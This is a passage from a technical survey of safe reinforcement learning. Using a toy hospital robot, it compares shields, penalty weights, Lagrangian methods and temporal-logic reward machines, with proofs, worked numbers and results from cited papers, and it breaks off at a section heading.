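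Another common design, the δ-shield, has the same problem. It compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. In an example by Heck and colleagues, a robot must keep its total risk over three steps within 10%. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk, and the first two each offer a choice between a 10% risk and none, so the robot should take no avoidable risk. A δ-shield can still allow both risky choices, which raises the total risk to 27%.

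### Why no shield can be both safe and permissive

Having a shield keep a record of past risks does not fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield is both safe and permissive, even if it remembers the entire run.

Their example can be adapted to the hospital. The robot makes one delivery, to ward A or ward B with equal probability, and then parks. Each ward has a slow, safe route and a quick route on which the robot has a 2% chance of sliding into the stairwell. The specification limits the total risk to 1%.

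| Policy | Risk in A | Risk in B | Total risk | Obeys the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick in A, slow in B | 2% | 0 | 1% | yes |
| Slow in A, quick in B | 0 | 2% | 1% | yes |
| Quick in both | 2% | 2% | 2% | no |

Suppose the robot has arrived in ward A and proposes the quick route. The shield's decision can depend on what the robot has done so far, but not on what it would have done in ward B. If the shield blocks the quick route, it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. A permissive shield must therefore allow the quick route in ward A and, for the same reason, in ward B. But then it also leaves the third policy unchanged, so the shield is not safe.

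The argument is the same in the original example, where the limit is 50% and each risky action is certain to end badly. But the argument doesn't apply to every environment. For example, if only ward A had a quick route, the total risk would be 1% and the shield could always allow that route.

Heck and colleagues offer several shields with weaker guarantees. An optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible in situations the run did not reach. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it allows the quick route in both wards, for a total risk of 2% when the specification permits only 1%. A pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour in those situations. It is always safe, but it blocks both quick routes, so the robot uses none of the permitted risk.

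Between the two are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. One saturated shield allows the quick route only in ward A, and another allows it only in ward B. Others divide the risk between the wards, for instance by letting the robot take the quick route with a probability of up to one half in each.

### What this means for an unknown reward

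When the rule is absolute, the engineer can build the shield without knowing anything about the operator, because the shield never excludes her best safe policy. If the specification tolerates some risk, the engineer may need to know something about her. In the two wards, the engineer has to choose between saturated shields, and the best choice depends on the operator's reward.

Suppose the quick route is worth an extra 10 to one operator in ward A and an extra 1 in ward B, while a second operator has the opposite preferences. Their average gains per delivery, compared with always taking the slow route, are:

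| Shield | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Quick route only in A | 5 | 0.5 |
| Quick route only in B | 0.5 | 5 |
| Quick route up to half the time in each | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Each operator could gain 5 without exceeding the limit, but no single saturated shield makes this possible for both. Whichever one the engineer chooses will exclude a safe policy that would have earned at least one operator more.

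Heck and colleagues do not know a general algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, so they build one step by step from a log of past choices. The program starts with the safest actions and adds each logged choice only if the riskiest policy the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because choices added early can use up the risk allowance that later ones would need. If the log comes from the first operator's shifts, the shield may use the whole allowance in ward A and leave none for the second operator.

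The program can also build the shield while the robot works, but it must wait until the end of each episode to update it. If it updated the shield during an episode, it could approve the quick route in whichever ward the robot reached, which would again allow a total risk of 2%.

They tested these shields on a small corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem. The table gives results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

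| Environment | No shield | Classical shield | δ-shield variant | Shield built during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% / all | 0 / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% / all | 0 / 77% | 47.9% / all | 6.2% / 87% |
| Smaller drone grid | 24.0% / all | 0 / 21% | 24.0% / all | 16.0% / 54% |
| Larger drone grid | 91.2% / all | 0 / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% |

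The new shield stayed within the limit everywhere and allowed more choices than the classical one. On the larger drone grid, the δ-shield variant allowed even more. It also stayed within the limit there, although it doesn't guarantee this. The comparison measures allowed choices rather than reward, and one blocked shortcut may matter more to an operator than many minor corrections.

### Shielding against the worst plausible model

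Heck and colleagues' shields require exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and also let the learner decide how to divide the permitted risk.

The shield gives the robot a violation budget, which is the maximum probability with which it may still break the rule. At each step, the learner chooses an action and a budget for every state that could come next. The average of these next budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. In the hospital, the robot starts with 1%. Wards A and B are equally likely, so it can assign 2% to one and nothing to the other, which averages 1%. It has to assign these budgets before it knows which ward it will enter, so it can't claim 2% in both.

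One shield can therefore serve both operators, with the learner choosing the division of risk that suits the current reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and that, under mild conditions, for every safe policy the shield allows one that earns essentially as much. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the robot's history and proposed action, because this shield also receives in advance the amount of risk the learner plans to take in each place.

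When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method runs each action in each state many times in a simulator and calculates a range of plausible values for every transition. The shield uses the worst values in these ranges. For example, suppose the simulated robot uses the ward corridor 1,000 times without a slide. A standard 95% interval for the chance of a slide is 0 to 0.37%. If the limit is 5% per shift, the robot can make only 13 trips through the corridor each shift, because a fourteenth would bring the worst-case total to 5.03%. After 10,000 simulated trips without a slide, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.037%, and 20 trips have a worst-case risk of only 0.7%.

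The engineer needs a simulator that can start in any state, or at least one that covers everything relevant to safety. They must also know either which transitions are possible or the lowest probability of any possible transition. The guarantee then holds during and after learning with a chosen confidence (95% in the experiments). It covers the robot's behaviour under the shield, but not the sampling beforehand.

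The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with coloured bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With too few samples, the method sometimes couldn't produce a shield, because even the safest policy might have exceeded the safety limit in the worst case. With somewhat more samples, the robots were safe but earned less than under a shield with exact probabilities. This gap narrowed as samples increased. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more, but it frequently broke the safety limit when there were few samples.

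Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that their own shields always met the limit. However, each evaluation used 15 episodes, and a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of safety than these tests.

### Shields that adapt while the robot learns

A hospital may have no simulator. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities from the robot's experience while it learns its task. The engineer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

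By default, a program updates the estimates and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the robot could then keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%, assuming the worst plausible probabilities. If no action qualifies, the shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

No theorem bounds this method's total risk. The shield does not account for risks the robot took earlier, and on 5% of steps the robot bypasses the shield and picks at random from all actions. A 100-step episode has a 99% chance of including at least one such step, though many of these random choices will be harmless.

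Without the unprotected steps, a cautious shield would block a route the robot has never tried, because the range of plausible risks for that route is wide. The robot would then never collect the data that might show the route to be safe. In two of the five test environments, restricting exploration to allowed actions kept the robot from finding better routes.

One environment shows the cost in reward particularly clearly. The robot earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous. These are averages for the final policies from 100 repetitions:

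| | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | about 4% |

The shield with exact probabilities reduced the reward by 10.5. Having to learn the probabilities cost another 11.6, with almost no gain in safety.

The shield's effect also depends on how many steps it looks ahead. In another environment, the robot chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state, and then follows its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the robot took the dangerous road, with a reward of 9.57 and a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode, the same as without a shield. When the shield looked ahead 100 steps or more, the robot took the safe road, with a reward of 5.12 and no violations.

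A longer lookahead isn't always better for the operator. Near the gravity well, increasing it from 100 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 8.27 to 1.24.

In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, 8.3% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, above the shield's 5% threshold. The shield mostly had to fall back on the actions with the lowest estimated risk. Brorholt and colleagues explain that routes the robot has used often can look safer than unexplored ones simply because their estimates are more precise. The shield may then keep the robot on a mediocre route when a safer one exists.

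Shield updates also make it harder for the robot to learn from the operator. In three environments, the reward fell temporarily after an update because the robot had adapted its policy to the old shield. An operator who had just taught the robot her preferred route might find that the next update blocked it.

### A backup policy and a budget for each step

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once. The task policy is trained to maximize the reward, and the backup policy is trained only to avoid violations. The shield lets the task policy act if the backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk of violation below that step's limit. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately. The limits add up to the total permitted risk, so a 5% total over 100 steps might allow 0.05% per step.

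To address the distortion that a post-shield can cause, they also have the learner assign a value of zero to any action the shield rejects. Since all rewards are zero or more, the learner gains nothing by proposing blocked actions.

The method has three modes, which require different knowledge:

- With exact transition probabilities, the guarantee applies from the start of training.
- If the robot estimates the probabilities, the guarantee holds with high probability once it has tried every action in every state often enough.
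- If the robot learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning.

The last two modes also assume that the danger of an unsafe action shows within a fixed number of steps, *H*. In the second mode, the required number of visits to each state and action grows with |S|(*H*/ε′)², where |S| is the number of states and ε′ is an error smaller than the step's limit. For 20 states, ten steps and a limit of 0.05%, this is about 8 billion visits, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. A ward robot would never make that many visits, so its guarantee would depend on a good model from the start.

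The theorem on total risk seems to need another condition. It assumes that the backup policy's risk at the start is below the total limit, but it doesn't subtract this risk from the limits for later steps. Suppose the total limit is 5% over ten steps, or 0.5% per step, and the robot starts on a slippery patch where every move has a 4% chance of a violation. The backup policy has to act first and incurs the 4% risk. The task policy may then take a risk of almost 0.5% on each of the other nine steps, which brings the total to about 8%. The engineer can prevent this by subtracting the unavoidable risk before dividing up the rest. The problem does not arise if the backup policy can avoid all risk from the start.

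Dividing a total risk limit equally across time steps can exclude useful actions. If an operator needs one urgent delivery by a route with a 3% risk, a total limit of 5% would permit it, but dividing that limit over 100 steps would allow only 0.05% per step and rule it out. Goodall and Belardinelli call equal division overly conservative. They describe a version that carries unused risk forward and subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

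Even so, their method earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier shield for known probabilities that divides risk among the possible next states. ProbShield can in theory preserve the best policy under the total limit, but the learner must choose from a much more complicated set of actions.

| Environment | Required safety | RecReg: return | RecReg: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
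|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method fell below the required safety level once, by no more than the reported margin of error. In the media-streaming task, RecReg's higher return may be partly due to the greater risk it took. In the other three tasks, it had both a higher return and a better safety figure. A shield that excludes no safe policy in theory can therefore still reduce reward in practice if the learner does not find the best policy in the time available.

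### When the robot does not know where it is

All these shields assume that the robot knows its current state. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) considers robots whose sensors don't fully reveal that state. The shield keeps a list of every state the robot could be in, given what it has done and observed, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them.

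Suppose the robot doesn't know which end of the service corridor it is at. Moving left would take it to the dock from one end and into the stairwell from the other, so the shield blocks that move. If the robot then reads a room number that it could see only near the dock, the shield rules out the other end and allows the move.

The engineer must know which transitions are possible and which observations each state can produce, but does not need their probabilities. Given this information, the shield guarantees that the robot never enters a forbidden state, during or after learning. It can also keep the robot out of states from which it could no longer reach a goal. Under mild assumptions, the robot then reaches a goal with probability one, although there is no limit on how long this takes.

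The main difficulty is the number of possible lists. A hospital with 20 locations has 2²⁰ − 1 possible lists, or about a million. Carr and colleagues divide the environment into smaller parts and compute a shield for each. If the hospital has four areas with five locations each, every area has only 31 possible lists, not counting the locations just across its borders. Each partial shield must also include these border locations, or it could let the robot step into a forbidden state in a neighboring area. The combined shield allows an action only if all the partial shields do.

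In tests, dividing the problem saved a lot of time on large problems. On a 16-by-16 grid with traps, it reduced the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. On a 20-by-20 grid, the divided method finished in 1,605 seconds, while the undivided one ran out of time. On the smallest grid, the divided method took two seconds instead of one.

The operator may lose reward because the shield treats every possible location alike. It blocks a useful move whether the chance that the robot is beside the stairwell is one in a million or one in two. As in Wen and colleagues' method, the guarantee also fails if the model omits a possible move, because the shield may then leave the robot's true location off its list of possible locations.

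## One objective that ranks the specification above the reward

Pruning and shielding both need a model of the environment, even if it is only a list of possible transitions. An engineer without such a model can instead combine the specification and the operator's reward in one objective and give it to an ordinary reinforcement learner. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

J_op(π) + λV(π)

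Here J_op is the operator's discounted reward, V measures how well the policy satisfies the specification, and λ is the weight on V. For a rule such as "never enter the stairwell", the engineer can instead subtract a penalty *C* for each violation.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the operator's reward for a step always lies between r_min and r_max. Suppose also that the robot can always avoid a violation, and that an action which breaks the rule does so at once and with certainty. From the moment it takes such an action, the robot can earn at most r_max/(1 − γ) − *C*. If it obeys the rule, it earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). Obeying is therefore always better if

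*C* > (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With a reward range of 1 and γ = 0.99, any penalty above 100 is enough.

A delay between the choice and the violation raises this figure, because discounting shrinks the penalty. If the robot makes its choice 100 steps before the violation, a penalty of 100 counts for only 37 at that point, so *C* must exceed 273. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) covers such delays in a setting where a violation also ends the robot's work, leaving it in the unsafe state with a penalty on every later step. If an unsafe action leads there within *H* steps, a penalty per step above (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max is enough, by the same comparison of the two extremes. With rewards between 0 and 1, this threshold is 0.11 for *H* = 10 and 1.73 for *H* = 100.

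Risky actions need much larger penalties. If an action breaks the rule only 1% of the time, the robot expects to pay only *C*/100 for taking it, so the sufficient penalty rises from 100 to 10,000. Shah and colleagues prove a general version for the weighted sum. Suppose every policy that misses the highest specification score misses it by more than ε. Then any weight

λ > (r_max − r_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

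makes the best policy for the sum one that has the highest score and, among those, the highest reward. If V is the probability of satisfying the specification and ε is 0.01, this again gives 10,000.

The slippery patch in the toy hospital can require a very large penalty. The operator who wants speed gains 1 per step, or 6 per round trip, when the robot uses the ward corridor instead of the service corridor. If one trip in a thousand ends in the stairwell and someone then puts the robot back on its route, the penalty per slide must exceed 6,000 to make the service corridor the better choice. If the chance is one in a million, the penalty must exceed 6 million. The engineer usually doesn't know this chance.

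The gap ε may also be zero. Shah and colleagues note that a gap always exists when there are finitely many policies, but infinitely many policies may come ever closer to the highest score. For example, a robot could toss a weighted coin at the start and break the rule only on heads. Making heads rarer brings its score arbitrarily close to the highest. The weighted sum can still work here, because the coin-tossing robot's total is an average of two other policies' totals, so it cannot exceed both. But if no policy attains the highest score, no weight is large enough. Raising λ then makes the learner pursue ever smaller improvements in the score, however much reward the operator loses.

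All these bounds grow in proportion to the range of the operator's reward, whose scale is arbitrary. So if breaking the rule can increase the reward at all, no penalty fixed in advance is large enough for every operator. The engineer can limit the range by accepting only ratings from, say, 0 to 10, but still has to know how likely the risky actions are to cause a violation.

Setting a very large penalty to be safe slows learning. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) tested penalties between 0 and 5 on a small grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the robot's own. Large penalties lengthened training, and with small ones the robot learned a policy that entered the lava too often.

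They also derive a penalty for tasks that end and have no discounting:

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish the task. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of finishing safely. It is 1 in the deterministic example and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. In that example, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, the safe goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. The robot goes to the unsafe state until the penalty there exceeds 2, the threshold the formula also gives.

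A smaller penalty doesn't always lead to unsafe behaviour, contrary to what Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim. If the unsafe state lies at the end of a longer one-way route, the shortest route is safe even with no penalty.

Their learning algorithm doesn't need the reward range in advance. It tracks the highest and lowest rewards and value estimates so far, and sets the penalty from the difference. If a new operator uses larger numbers, the penalty grows after those rewards appear. But the algorithm assumes that K is 1. In a more random environment, the penalty rises gradually as the robot enters unsafe states, so the robot has to break the rule to learn how large the penalty should be.

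### Adjusting the weight during training

Lagrangian methods also change the weight as they go. The engineer sets a budget *d* for the cost of violations, and the learner maximises

J_op(π) − λ(J_C(π) − *d*)

where J_C is the policy's average violation cost. After each policy update, the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − *d*))

with a small step size α. The multiplier rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below.

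In the toy hospital without the slippery patch, let the cost be the share of steps in the stairwell and the budget 0.05. The stairwell routine has a cost of 0.5 and earns the first operator 6 per step, or 6 − 0.5λ after the deduction. The ward corridor earns 4. When λ is below 4, the learner takes the stairwell and each update raises λ by 0.45α. When λ is above 4, the learner takes the corridor and each update lowers λ by 0.05α. The multiplier therefore hovers around 4 for the first operator, and around 6 for the operator who wants quiet. These are the penalties that the two rewards require, and the engineer does not need to know them to set up the learner.

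However, the learner makes one update in the stairwell for every nine in the corridor. Its average cost is exactly 0.05, so it uses the whole budget. If training stops at the wrong moment, the final policy always takes the stairwell. A budget of zero avoids this, but then the multiplier λ can never fall. If the robot keeps entering the stairwell while exploring, or if every useful route carries some risk, λ keeps rising until the robot stops making deliveries.

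Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine this scheme with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Their method, PPO-LTL, works as follows:

1. A program translates each LTL rule into an automaton that runs alongside the robot.
2. When the automaton takes a transition that signals a violation, it outputs a cost, with a weight that reflects the rule's importance. For a goal the robot has yet to reach, the cost stays high until it gets there.
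3. PPO updates the policy using the estimated advantage of each action for the reward, minus λ times its estimated disadvantage for each rule.
4. Each rule's multiplier rises or falls according to that rule's budget.

The costs depend on the automaton's state, so the method can express rules about the order of events. But its convergence theorem is weak. Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help. Only part of their error bound shrinks with more training. The bound for the multiplier includes the largest possible excess over the budget, so it can't guarantee that the final policy stays within the budget. The proof also caps λ, which brings back the problem of scale, because with large enough rewards λ reaches its cap before the violations stop.

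The main experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with three random seeds per method. These are some of the results, with the spread across seeds:

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (no temporal logic) | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO-LTL, strict budget | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
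| PPO-LTL, relaxed budget | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Collision costs only, loose budget | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

PPO-LTL had the lowest average collision rates, but the differences are uncertain because there were only three seeds and the spreads were wide. One version without temporal rules completed slightly more of the route on average. The strict version of PPO-LTL had an average cost of 0.25, more than twelve times its budget of 0.02. The relaxed version had a cost of 0.08, within its budget of 0.1.

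In a second environment, where a robot moved between coloured zones, plain PPO hit walls least often (3.7%, against 4.3% and 4.7% for the two versions of PPO-LTL). Zhang and colleagues point out that plain PPO cannot enforce rules about the order of zones, which the wall-hit rate doesn't measure.

### Cycle experience replay

Even with a suitable weight, a learner may ignore the specification because it finds the operator's reward first. Suppose the robot must repeatedly visit a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. It earns no reward for meeting the specification until it happens to complete a full round. If it earns the operator's reward before then, it can settle on a policy that never completes a round.

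Shah and colleagues start from a specification score that counts visits to accepting states. The first visit adds γ_φ, the second γ_φ², and so on, regardless of the time between them. A robot that parks on the dock and one that keeps returning to it therefore get the same score over an endless run. This removes the small bias towards idleness in the scheme with two discount factors.

But the bias returns in training because runs are finite. With γ_φ = 0.99, a parked robot scores about 45 in 60 steps, while one that docks every six steps scores about 9.5. If λ is 100, this difference gives the parked robot an advantage of over 3,500, far more than the 240 that an operator would give for ten handovers. The problem is smaller for specifications like the three-region patrol, which the robot can't satisfy by standing still.

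Cycle experience replay (CyclER) makes this score less sparse. Before training, a program lists the automaton's paths from the initial state to an accepting state, and its cycles from one accepting state to the next, leaving out detours. After each training run, it does the following:

1. It divides the run at each visit to an accepting state.
2. For each listed path or cycle, it calculates what the robot would earn in that part of the run if each transition on the path paid 1 divided by the path's length. Each transition pays only once until the next accepting visit.
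3. It picks the path or cycle with the highest total and assigns those rewards to the steps that earned them.

Suppose a run visits the red region and then the green one before it ends. One path requires all three regions at once, and the run earns nothing on it. A second requires red, then yellow and green together, and the run earns ½ for red. A third requires red, green and yellow in turn, and the run earns ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔. CyclER picks the third, so the learner gets a reward for both visits even though the run never completed a round. The second path would have been a poor guide because the yellow and green regions do not overlap, but CyclER does not need this information in advance.

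Where the propositions have numerical measures, such as the distance to a region, a variant also rewards the robot for getting closer to the next transition. Shah and colleagues used this variant in the two harder environments below. A programmed reward played the part of the operator, mostly by paying for visits to bonus regions or charging for hazards. Each pair gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the reward:

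| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER and programmed reward | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| Sparse score and programmed reward | 0 / 103.4 | 0 / −3.8 | 0 / 118.8 |
| Sparse score only | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |

With the sparse score, the learner ignored the specification in all three environments. CyclER always completed some rounds but earned much less reward. Including the programmed reward in training still helped. In FlatWorld, a CyclER policy trained without it made 2.2 visits but earned a reward of only 27.4.

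The results depended heavily on λ. In FlatWorld, CyclER made no accepting visits with λ = 100 or 200 and earned rewards of 62.7 and 69.6. With λ = 300, it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and with λ = 400, it made 2.1 visits and earned 34.3. If the bonus regions gave ten times as much reward, λ would have to be ten times as large to keep the same balance. Shah and colleagues chose λ by trying several values and say they have no systematic way to find it. The engineer would have to repeat the search for a new operator.

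Given certain assumptions, the best policy under CyclER's reward provably satisfies the formula with nearly the highest possible probability, but a neural network may not find that policy. When training fails, the engineer can't easily tell whether λ was too small or the learner never discovered a full cycle. CyclER also offers little help if the automaton has few intermediate steps and the propositions have no numerical measures.

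### Why the best policy may need infinite memory

Kazemi and colleagues keep the strict ranking of the original two-step problem and use the operator's average reward in the second step. They call this ranking a lexicographic objective.

One of their examples shows how much reward is available. Put in hospital terms, the dock is one step from the nurses' station, and the operator gives 1 for each step the robot waits at the station and nothing for other steps. The robot must also return to the dock again and again (G F *d*). If it waits *k* steps, goes to the dock and comes back, it earns *k* in *k* + 2 steps, for an average of

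*k* / (*k* + 2)

No policy can earn more than 1 on average. With *k* = 18, the robot earns 18/20 = 0.9, within 0.1 of this optimum. To get within 0.01, it needs *k* = 198. But no finite-memory policy that keeps docking can earn exactly 1, because it spends some fixed positive share *f* of its steps at the dock in the long run and so earns at most 1 − *f*.

A robot with infinite memory can reach 1 by waiting one step in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. After *n* rounds, its average is

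(1 + 2 + … + *n*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n* + 2*n*) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 5)

The average reward is 0.96 after 95 rounds and approaches 1. The robot still docks infinitely often, but the visits become so rare that they no longer affect the average. With discounted reward, by contrast, no policy is optimal in the similar "eventually" example, even with infinite memory.

### The two-layer reward machine

To find a policy close to the optimum, Kazemi and colleagues build a reward machine with two copies, or layers, of the specification's automaton:

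- **First layer.** The robot receives the operator's reward. After each step, the machine switches to the second layer with probability β.
- **Second layer.** The robot receives the operator's reward plus a negative number c₁. It returns to the first layer when the automaton takes an accepting transition, such as the one for docking. The engineer chooses c₁ below r_min − r_max, so that every step here pays less than any step in the first layer.
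- **Resets.** At a cost given by another negative number, c₂, the robot can return the automaton to its initial state, or return to the first layer without an accepting transition.

The robot spends most of its time earning the operator's reward but occasionally has to make a visit that the specification requires. The resets change only the machine's memory, not the robot's position. They are necessary because the learning algorithm needs every state of the product to be reachable from every other, and an automaton can break this condition. For example, the automaton for "eventually always at the dock, or eventually always away from it" may commit to one alternative and be unable to return.

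In the waiting example, let β = 0.05 and c₁ = −1.1. The robot waits 20 steps on average before the machine switches, then goes to the dock and back. The operator's average reward is 20/22, or about 0.91, so 1/β has the same role as *k*. The robot itself receives less, because the two steps in the second layer cost 1.1 each:

(20 − 2.2) / 22 ≈ 0.81

The robot could also use a reset instead of docking. If c₂ = −2 and the reset takes one step, this earns (20 − 2)/21 ≈ 0.86, so the robot would stay at the station forever and break the rule. If c₂ = −5, the reset earns only 0.71, so docking is better. The threshold is about −3, but the engineer can't find it without knowing the hospital and the operator's reward. The proof by Kazemi and colleagues gives a more cautious value, c₁/β − r_max(1 − β)/β, which is −41 here.

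### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem says that for any permitted loss ε, there is a threshold for β. For every β below it, there is a threshold for c₂. If c₂ is below that, every memoryless policy on the product that maximises the machine's average reward has two properties:

1. It satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability.
2. The operator's average reward is within ε of the most that any such policy can achieve.

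The proof works because the second layer has little effect on the average when β is small. The optimal policy is then the one that scores highest on the operator's reward, provided resets are penalized too heavily to be worth using. This policy needs only finite memory, to track the automaton's state and the current layer.

A second theorem removes the loss ε by letting β shrink towards zero as the robot runs, which requires infinite memory. As stated, the theorem allows any sequence that approaches zero, but some sequences shrink too fast. If β at step *i* is 1/(*i* + 1)², the expected number of switches in the endless run is less than one. In the waiting example, the robot would then stop docking with probability one and violate the formula. The probabilities need to add up to infinity, as they do for 1/(*i* + 1). This choice satisfies the formula, but it gives only about 13 dockings in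 the first million steps, which would be too few for many hospitals.

Differential Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward along with the value of each action, can learn the policy without a model. Its convergence proof applies only in the limit and assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every state. The robot may therefore go without docking for long periods while it learns.

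Kazemi and colleagues tested the lexicographic method on seven tasks with 2 to 28 states in the environment and up to 896 in the product. The learned policies satisfied the formula with probability one in every task, after less than two seconds of computing on average. In the waiting example, the average reward was 0.999 out of 1. Their default, a fixed β of 0.05, would give only 0.91, so they probably used a smaller or shrinking β here. In the other six tasks, the optimum was 0 and the results ranged from −0.100 to 0.004. They chose the parameters by hand and did not compare the method with any other.

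They did run a comparison for the first goal alone, with 200 random parameter settings per method and 10 million training steps each. The robot learned in one run, without being returned to its starting position. On many tasks, two earlier methods based on discounting, including the scheme with two discount factors, failed with every setting. The average-reward method succeeded with at least one setting on every task. When the robot could return to its start during training, the earlier methods also worked, and were faster on some tasks.

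### Where the method applies

The method requires the formula to express absolute liveness, which means that a run that satisfies the formula still satisfies it after any finite history is added in front. "Return to the dock again and again" has this property. The hospital's full specification does not, because a history that includes the stairwell violates it whatever happens next.

Ordinary liveness isn't enough either. "The robot starts at the dock or eventually reaches the nurses' station" is a liveness property, since the robot can still reach the station after any history. A run that starts at the dock and never reaches the station satisfies this property, but the same run violates it if we add a first step where the robot is at neither place.

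Kazemi and colleagues note that putting "eventually" (F) in front of any satisfiable formula φ makes it an absolute liveness formula. For the hospital, F φ requires only that the robot stay out of the stairwell and keep returning to the dock from some point on, so the robot could enter the stairwell a thousand times first. This weaker rule suits a learner that cannot start again after a mistake, but it does not protect people on the stairs.

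The environment must also be communicating, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other. The theorem fails if the robot can fall down the stairs and be unable to get back up. A weaker condition, which allows states that the robot eventually leaves for good, is enough for formulas such as G F *d*, whose truth doesn't change when a finite history is added or removed. In a communicating environment, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness formula is 0 or 1, because the robot can keep trying until it reaches a part where it can satisfy the formula forever.

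Finally, the robot needs to receive the operator's reward as a number after each step. The default training run in the experiments lasted a million steps, so a person giving one rating per second would need more than eleven days without a break. The engineer also needs to know the range of these ratings to choose c₁ and c₂, so the method doesn't solve the problem of unknown scale.

### "Again and again" and "never"

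The robot can satisfy a liveness rule while it is still learning if it starts with more knowledge of the environment. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities. The robot learns the rewards and the exact probabilities as it acts.

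In the paper's example, one action makes progress on the formula and another may give more reward. The robot tries both often enough to estimate their rewards. If the second action looks better, the robot takes it for *K* steps, then takes the first action once, and repeats this cycle forever. Because it never stops returning to the first action, it satisfies the formula with probability one even if its estimates are wrong. With a chosen level of confidence, its average reward is within a chosen margin of the best. In environments where the robot can satisfy the formula on every possible run, a version of this strategy with infinite memory does so, with the same guarantee on reward.

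Křetínský and colleagues explain that safety rules allow a simpler method with two separate phases, like Wen and colleagues'. For a rule such as "return to the dock again and again", a fixed list of allowed actions either permits endless delay or forbids harmless delays. Turning such a rule into a safety rule can leave the reward arbitrarily far below the best possible. The two-layer machine avoids this by sending the robot to the dock from time to time and leaving it free in between.

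The hospital's specification includes both kinds of rule, so an engineer who knows the possible transitions could combine the methods. A program would first remove every action that could lead to the stairwell. In the toy hospital, the dock, the two corridors and the nurses' station can still be reached from one another, and only G F *d* remains. The two-layer machine's theorem then applies to this smaller environment. The robot would never enter the stairwell, even during learning, but the guarantee that it keeps docking and earns nearly the best reward would hold only once learning had converged. A new operator might need different values of c₁ and c₂ to suit her scale.

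## Learning preferences as weights on the specification

A penalty or a weight λ has to match the size of the operator's rewards, which the engineer does not know. This problem does not arise if the operator has no separate reward and her preferences instead adjust the score that the specification gives to a run. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced a logic that does this by attaching positive weights to the parts of a formula and to moments in time.

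### Why the weights cannot change the sign

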